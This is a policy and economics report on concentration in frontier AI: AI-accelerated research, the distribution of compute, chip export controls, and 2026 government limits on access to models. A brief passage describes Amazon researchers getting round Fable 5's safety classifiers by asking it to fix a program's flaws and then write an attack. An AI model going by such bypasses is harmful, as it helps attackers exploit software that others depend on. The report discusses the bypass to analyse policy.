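Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

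0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, output rises with the square root of research labour. Making algorithms improve three times as fast then takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

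Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity differs from the whole company's. Cotra's figure also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this ranged from easily to hardly at all. If Cotra is roughly right, a rival could not match the speed-up by hiring people and would need its own AI systems that could do research nearly as well as the leader's.

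### Whether rivals are speeding up too

METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could mean that the industry sped up less than Anthropic did, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

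OpenAI is also trying to automate research. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September OpenAI also described its work on automating research.

The public lags offer a rough test for the open-weight developers. Suppose they were three months behind in October 2025 and kept their old speed while the leader doubled its own. After t months, they would be at the level that the leader reached after (t − 3)/2 months. From the third month onwards, therefore,

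lag = t − (t − 3)/2 = (t + 3)/2.

The lag would grow by half a month every month. The next table compares this with the measurements.

| Date | Expected lag if followers kept their old speed | Measured lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to May 2026 | About 4 months on average | 4 months |
| June 2026 | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| September 2026 | 7 months | 4.4 months |
| Early November 2026 | 8 months | 2 months |

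Only the first row fits the idea that the leader was pulling away. The measurements come from different indices, and the last is for a model on the day of its release, so no single row is strong evidence. The leader's speed-up is also less visible in public than METR's estimate suggests, because that estimate includes unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 without the newest of those models, but using that figure lowers the expected lag in November only to about seven months.

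Open-weight developers therefore seem to have sped up too, at least on public tests. They may have done so by using their own AI, learning from the leaders' models or preparing better for the tests. Better preparation would make the apparent catch-up partly an illusion, and it is hard to rule out because open-weight models lag further behind on private tests.

Followers can fall further behind the leader in ability even if their lag in time stays the same. If the whole industry starts to progress twice as fast, a four-month lag covers as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

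### Which views the evidence favours

The evidence suggests that a few large companies will probably build transformative AI first, and that many other developers will be able to build it within about a year. It gives less support to a single runaway leader, because the top position has changed hands so often and followers' publicly visible lags have not clearly widened. But METR's findings make a runaway leader considerably more plausible than it was in 2025. A doubling of the pace is already a large effect, and it appeared while people still directed most of the research.

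The most informative trend would be the followers' lag on private tests, measured the same way every few months. It was eight to ten months in mid-2026. If the leaders keep progressing twice as fast as the followers, the lag should reach about 14 to 16 months by mid-2027. That would be strong evidence that the followers aren't keeping up, whereas a lag still below ten months would suggest that they are speeding up along with the leaders.

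Only a comparison of the leading developers' unreleased models can show whether one has pulled away or a small group shares the lead. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators. If OpenAI and Google gave the same evaluators similar access, they could find out whether one developer's internal lead was growing before that lead showed up in any product.

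## Who controls the chips and data centres

Training a frontier model requires compute, but people disagree about whether control of compute decides who gets to build one. Chips are easy to count and few firms make them, so an owner or a government could in principle deny a developer access. The main counterexample is China, whose companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power and still release models less than a year behind the American leaders. But Chinese developers also use many chips they don't own, which weakens the example. OpenAI and Anthropic use even more chips owned by others, so ownership alone is a poor guide to what a developer can build.

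### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's own TPUs provide almost 4 million of those, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

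Even so, no single owner dominates. Meta has roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157.

The most unequal split possible would give one of the three a share as large as Google's and leave another with 11%, for a total of 1,471 points. Smaller owners would add a little to either figure. Ownership is therefore probably below the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market. A newcomer without a data centre can rent from four large owners, since Meta has no cloud business, or from smaller ones such as CoreWeave.

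These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates them from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports, and converts chips into H100 equivalents using their rated peak speed. One of Google's newest TPUs therefore counts as 2.3 H100s, even if its performance in practice differs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* also counts chips that a company controls as its own, even if outside investors have a partial claim on them or the company has pledged them to lenders. A company in financial trouble might lose some of these chips.

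### Who uses them

The table gives estimates by Epoch AI of the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
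| SpaceX's AI division | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |

The five add up to about 6.1 million. Vendors had sold about 20 million chips by then, but a chip takes months to go from the vendor to a working data centre, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and divides the power by what each type of server draws. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at rental prices, and got 1.64 million.

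The Anthropic figure is less certain. It is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which suggests it had less capacity than the memo claimed. But Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips may have cost it less than Nvidia's.

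#### Why owners and users differ

Google owns about three times as much compute as Google DeepMind uses. Roughly half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including businesses that use Google's Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that choose advertisements. Recommendation systems used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025, before Mark Zuckerberg gave frontier AI a higher priority.

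Developers can also rent chips from one another. Unlike most specialist AI developers, SpaceX's AI division owned most of the compute it used. Anthropic needed more chips to serve new customers as its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025.

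If all that money were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70

per H100-equivalent per hour. One-year rentals of an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024. The share of Colossus 2 makes the true price lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

A developer with enough paying customers can evidently get chips even from a direct competitor, which is some evidence against foreclosure. However, SpaceX had spare capacity and a less popular product, and an owner that was ahead of its competitors might prefer to keep its chips.

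#### Research and inference

Two developers with equal compute may do very different amounts of research. In 2025, when OpenAI had around a billion users, it divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, whereas research had taken a larger share in 2024. If the even split still held in December 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If it used 70% of its chips for this, it had about 830,000 H100-equivalents, so the two companies may have been much closer in research compute than in total compute.

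### What happens if two developers keep outgrowing the rest

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's illustration of the two leaders' growth, which starts OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 20%, assumes that both rates continue. Their share would then be

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t.

The table also shows how much compute would be left for everyone else.

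| Years from now | Share of the two leaders | Leaders' compute (start = 1) | Everyone else's compute (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 41% | 32 | 11 |
| 4 | 63% | 256 | 37 |
| 5 | 84% | 1,024 | 48 |

For most of this period, other users would still get more compute each year. Their total would peak at about 50 times the starting level shortly before the fifth year and then shrink, because the two leaders would need more than all the new chips. Higher prices would affect researchers at universities and start-ups before then. The cost of renting a chip for an hour had already risen about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Higher rents also affect people who use free open-weight models, because they still need chips to run them.

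The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the two leaders grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have 43% after five years. They would also need the chips' owners to cooperate. Google and Meta own about 35% of the world's AI compute. If that share stayed the same and Google and Meta kept all their chips for themselves, everyone else could use at most 65%. Google is unlikely to let Anthropic have so much compute that DeepMind runs short. It is more likely that four or five developers will together use most of the world's compute, which could happen sooner because they started with a larger combined share.

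### Concentration along the supply chain

Before a cloud company can rent out a chip, other firms have to design it, print its circuits, make its memory and assemble the parts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each of these stages with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, using figures available in July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

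| Stage | Largest suppliers | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models | One with 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Three with 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Three with 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One with 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML with 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

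High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in volume. Packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working AI chip. Lithography machines print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips require.

For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, which analysts estimate at 86%. The share looks smaller when measured by computing power, because Google and Amazon use chips of their own design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the total.

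Akimitsu concludes that debates about competition in AI focus on the least concentrated part of the industry. That criticism is fair if the worry is that one supplier could hold up everyone. But ASML sells machines to chip factories and doesn't choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, so a bottleneck at ASML affects how many chips exist more than which American developer gets them. TSMC has more influence over who gets chips, since it divides its packaging capacity between Nvidia, Google's suppliers and other customers.

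Such dominant suppliers matter most when a government tells them whom to supply. Akimitsu argues that the danger is then a loss of supply, not a higher price. If an input accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip and its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9% more, but without the input the chip can't be made. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in electronics. It required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so other countries could end China's dominance if they built the refineries they lack.

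#### Few countries, many firms

Akimitsu's low figure for models depends heavily on its source, one day of data from OpenRouter, which leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly or buy Claude from Anthropic. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July, although Chinese firms earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

An index based on revenue would probably be much higher. Anthropic was earning about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI about $50 billion. Suppose Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI, and many small developers shared another $32 billion. The three would then have 34%, 25% and 25% of a $200 billion market, for an index of

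34² + 25² + 25² = 2,406.

The figure for Google is a guess, but quite different guesses would still put the market above the 1,800 threshold.

Akimitsu's index for countries is 5,539, compared with about 490 for the organisations that release frontier models. The country index can be this much higher because many developers share a nationality. Ten equal firms divided evenly between two countries would give an index of 1,000 by firm and 5,000 by country. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. The 5,539 is provisional because it covers only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. Both figures also give a minor release the same weight as the year's best model.

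AI compute, like model releases, is concentrated in the United States and China, but it is split far less evenly between them. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China can therefore release as many models as the United States while having far less capacity to run them.

### Electricity

A company that can afford chips also needs electricity to run them. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections that their share will reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A typical new power plant now waits about five years for a connection to the American grid, up from less than two in 2008. Plants with a combined capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts are in the queue, though many may never go ahead. New transmission lines can take another four to eight years.

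These delays favour companies that already have powered sites. A start-up that raised $50 billion tomorrow could order chips, but it might have to rent space from a hyperscaler to use them before 2030. Access to power is another reason Anthropic would pay SpaceX a premium for a data centre that was already running.

China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 per megawatt, compared with roughly 900 for OpenAI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can tolerate less efficient chips, but the extra electricity doesn't fix the chip shortage. The whole Horinger site has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

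### American controls on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exporters get a licence. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed one to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

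The US then alternately loosened and tightened its policy on older chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments of half the number sold to American customers. US officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

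China's government held up many of the chips because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. About 600,000 H200s, with about as much compute as SpaceX's AI division used at the end of 2025, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments. They had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The United States still bans exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

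#### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could get round the ban by renting banned chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is

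12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

a very small cluster by frontier standards. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports the shipment.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's compute. Because they tend to be in much larger clusters, they make up a third of the compute it can use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. About 94% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of the rented compute that a rule restricting this access actually cut off would delay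 China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Cutting off half would delay it by five or six months.

The rule seems unlikely to cut off that much. It doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could try renting in Virginia. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance could claim the exemption for much of its work, and BIS would then have to verify what the chips were doing. Enforcement also depends on politics. Within about a week of the rule's release, Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, the former chief executive who had lobbied for looser controls.

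### Smuggled and home-made chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates that overlap substantially, one based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on evidence of sales inside China. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

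Chinese companies together owned roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, while OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million.

Chinese chipmakers' shipments are growing fast. The research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% to 678,000. But chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia worldwide in 2026.

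Memory is the main obstacle. The United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory to China, and no Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's total.

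Forecasts like this could prove wrong if a Chinese company, such as the memory maker CXMT, solved its manufacturing problems early. CXMT's high-bandwidth memory is reportedly in trial production, and the company has ample profits to spend on new factories. But Huawei would still have to close the gap in processors. It proposes to do so by stacking circuits vertically, and it doesn't expect to ship an AI chip built this way until 2030.

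### How far a shortage of chips holds a developer back

China's models are about as far behind as one would expect from its compute. By the earlier calculation, a developer with the leader's methods and a tenth of its chips would be six months to a year behind. General tests in 2026 mostly put Chinese models three to ten months behind. This suggests that a developer with far fewer chips can still build a given model, but later. It is only weak evidence that developers can do without chips.

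Copying helps much less with running a model than with building one. A developer can learn a method from a rival's paper or imitate a rival model's answers, but each additional AI worker needs more computing power. If American and Chinese data centres ran equally efficient models, the 72% of compute in the United States could support about seven times as many AI workers as the 10% in China. Because transformative AI would change the economy by doing much of its work, that difference could matter more than a few months' delay in building it.

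## How companies and governments decide who may use the strongest models

A developer with enough chips to serve everyone can still restrict who uses its models, and its government can force it to. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using two newer models, one of which had gone on general sale three days earlier.

### Degrees of access

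Someone who chats with a model in an app can do much less with it than someone who has its weights (its trained parameters). The table lists the main levels of access, from least to most.

| Degree | What the user can do | How easily the provider can withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Use a weaker model, or buy the results from someone who has access | Nothing to withdraw |
| Product | Ask questions and assign work in an app such as ChatGPT | At once |
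| Programming interface (API) | Build the model into other software, which sends it requests automatically | At once, though the customer's software may then stop working |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular job | At once, if the provider hosts the adapted model |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model on any suitable machine | Almost never |
| Knowledge of how the developer made it | Build a similar model, and perhaps a better one | Never |

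Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use Anthropic's Fable model send a prompt over the internet and get an answer. They never see its weights, design or code, so Anthropic can cut them off at any time.

Providers also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list retirement dates for Google's models. In September, Google moved the date for one image model from October 2026 to March 2027. Customers who fine-tune a model on Google's hosted service may have to repeat the work when Google retires that model.

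A sudden withdrawal does the most damage to API customers. After Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their sales platforms, coding tools and AI agents might be using the model even though no one had chosen it, for instance because the software automatically adopts the newest version. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advises companies to check their promises to customers before switching to another model.

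Google can't switch off a downloaded copy of its open-weight model Gemma 4. Google Cloud markets the model to governments and businesses that have to keep their data in a particular country. These customers still depend on Google or another developer to produce a better model later.

Knowledge of how a model was made is most useful to other developers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or methods for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. A hospital would have little use for these details and would benefit more from the weights. A rival developer with plenty of chips might prefer the methods to the weights, because it could also use them to build the next model.

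### The means of rationing

#### Price

The simplest way to ration a model is to charge for it. Developers usually charge more for each token a model writes than for each one it reads. Suppose an AI agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 500,000 while fixing a large program. The table shows what this would cost at five prices from 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

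| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $112.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $12.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | $1 | $6 | $5 |

A software company that saves a day of an engineer's time would hardly notice $112.50, but a student might not be able to pay $45. Everyone faces the same price, though, and newcomers can see what it is. Pricing does little for security, since a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service can afford all five models.

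#### Usage limits

People who pay a flat monthly fee have no financial reason to use a model less, so developers limit their usage. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, subscribers to most of its paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. From 8 July they had to buy extra credits to use it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Standard Enterprise accounts had no allowance for the model.

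A developer can ration speed in the same way. OpenAI planned to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on chips from Cerebras, but only for selected customers until it had more capacity.

#### Restricted release

Google makes its restricted releases through Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program, which offers defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so that they can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

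Developers often release one model in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask it and what it produces. If a classifier detects what looks like a dangerous hacking task, it blocks the answer, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Approved users of Mythos 5 face fewer blocks.

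The public therefore gets most of the model's abilities and loses much less than it would with no access. Security specialists without approval lose the most, because their legitimate work looks like an attack.

#### Exclusion by country or ownership

Anthropic was already withholding its best models from America's foreign adversaries before the government intervened, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Governments can also exclude companies based on who owns them, as the American rule on rented chips does.

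Rules that restrict access by location, ownership or nationality vary in how hard they are to apply. A provider can roughly locate users through their internet connection, although users can disguise their location. Checking who owns a company takes paperwork, and most providers have never asked users their nationality.

#### Internal deployment

Anthropic used Mythos Preview in-house for several weeks to look for software flaws before telling the public the model existed. Google uses Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it offers to Fairwind members, to speed up its own software development, according to SC Media. Outsiders usually learn of internal use only afterwards, if at all.

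### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven outside organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

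Its reason was that Mythos Preview was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

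An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and get users to install them. If both get the same model on the same day, the attackers may be faster. Anthropic expected others to develop models with similar abilities before long, so it wanted defenders to start early.

This is a good reason for a temporary restriction, and some of the benefits reach people outside the programme. For example, a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. But the partners also got weeks of experience with the strongest model available, while their smaller competitors got none. This has led to antitrust objections.

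The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies to the 50 or so organisations that then had access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives two reasons. One was security. The other was that David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, so more users might leave less compute for the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model, so the second reason reflects the government's interests as a customer more than its role as a regulator.

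OpenAI adopted a similar approach within weeks. At the end of April, it began giving GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber*).

### The June directive

On 2 June Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to develop secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials.

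A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. In tests, Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

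Two days after the release, Amazon called senior officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Amazon's involvement is odd because it owns a large stake in Anthropic and earns money when people use Anthropic's models.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

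#### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The aim was to give the government's security agencies time to prepare. Another person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access.

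#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if such a bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because every known safeguard has weaknesses of this kind. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

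Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write an attack for one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the report, also thought the government had overreacted. If a Chinese model could do the same work, the directive can't have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence.

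The government could answer that one small bypass suggests there are larger ones. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities. That risk would justify more testing and close monitoring of Fable 5. It is a weaker reason to cut off every foreigner at a few hours' notice, when nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of trying.

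#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press. The Indian Express reported that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, many of them already Glasswing members. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to it the next day.

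Anthropic made several concessions to get its models back online. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and compute for testing them. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

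#### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive depended on an unusual reading of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, yet the directive covered all foreigners.

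The government's best argument is that if a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation, then answering questions might amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review replies by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation, like reverse engineering, is laborious and incomplete.

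Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as required. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

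The legal case against the directive looks strong. But the government lifted the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never rule on them, and officials could use the same legal theory again.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

Before the release of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's assessment was milder. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without help.

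On 26 June OpenAI gave a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman had told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Government experts tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

People disagree about whether this was a form of licensing. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described the limit as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. After news spread that the government had cleared the wider release, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed out that Trump's order doesn't allow compulsory licensing.

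That is true of the order, but ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick used a different law against Anthropic. OpenAI could legally have refused the White House's request, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". That seems a fair description of June, but it fits later releases less well, since there is no public sign that officials had to approve each customer for them.

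Altman accepted the testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI added that the process kept its best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems.

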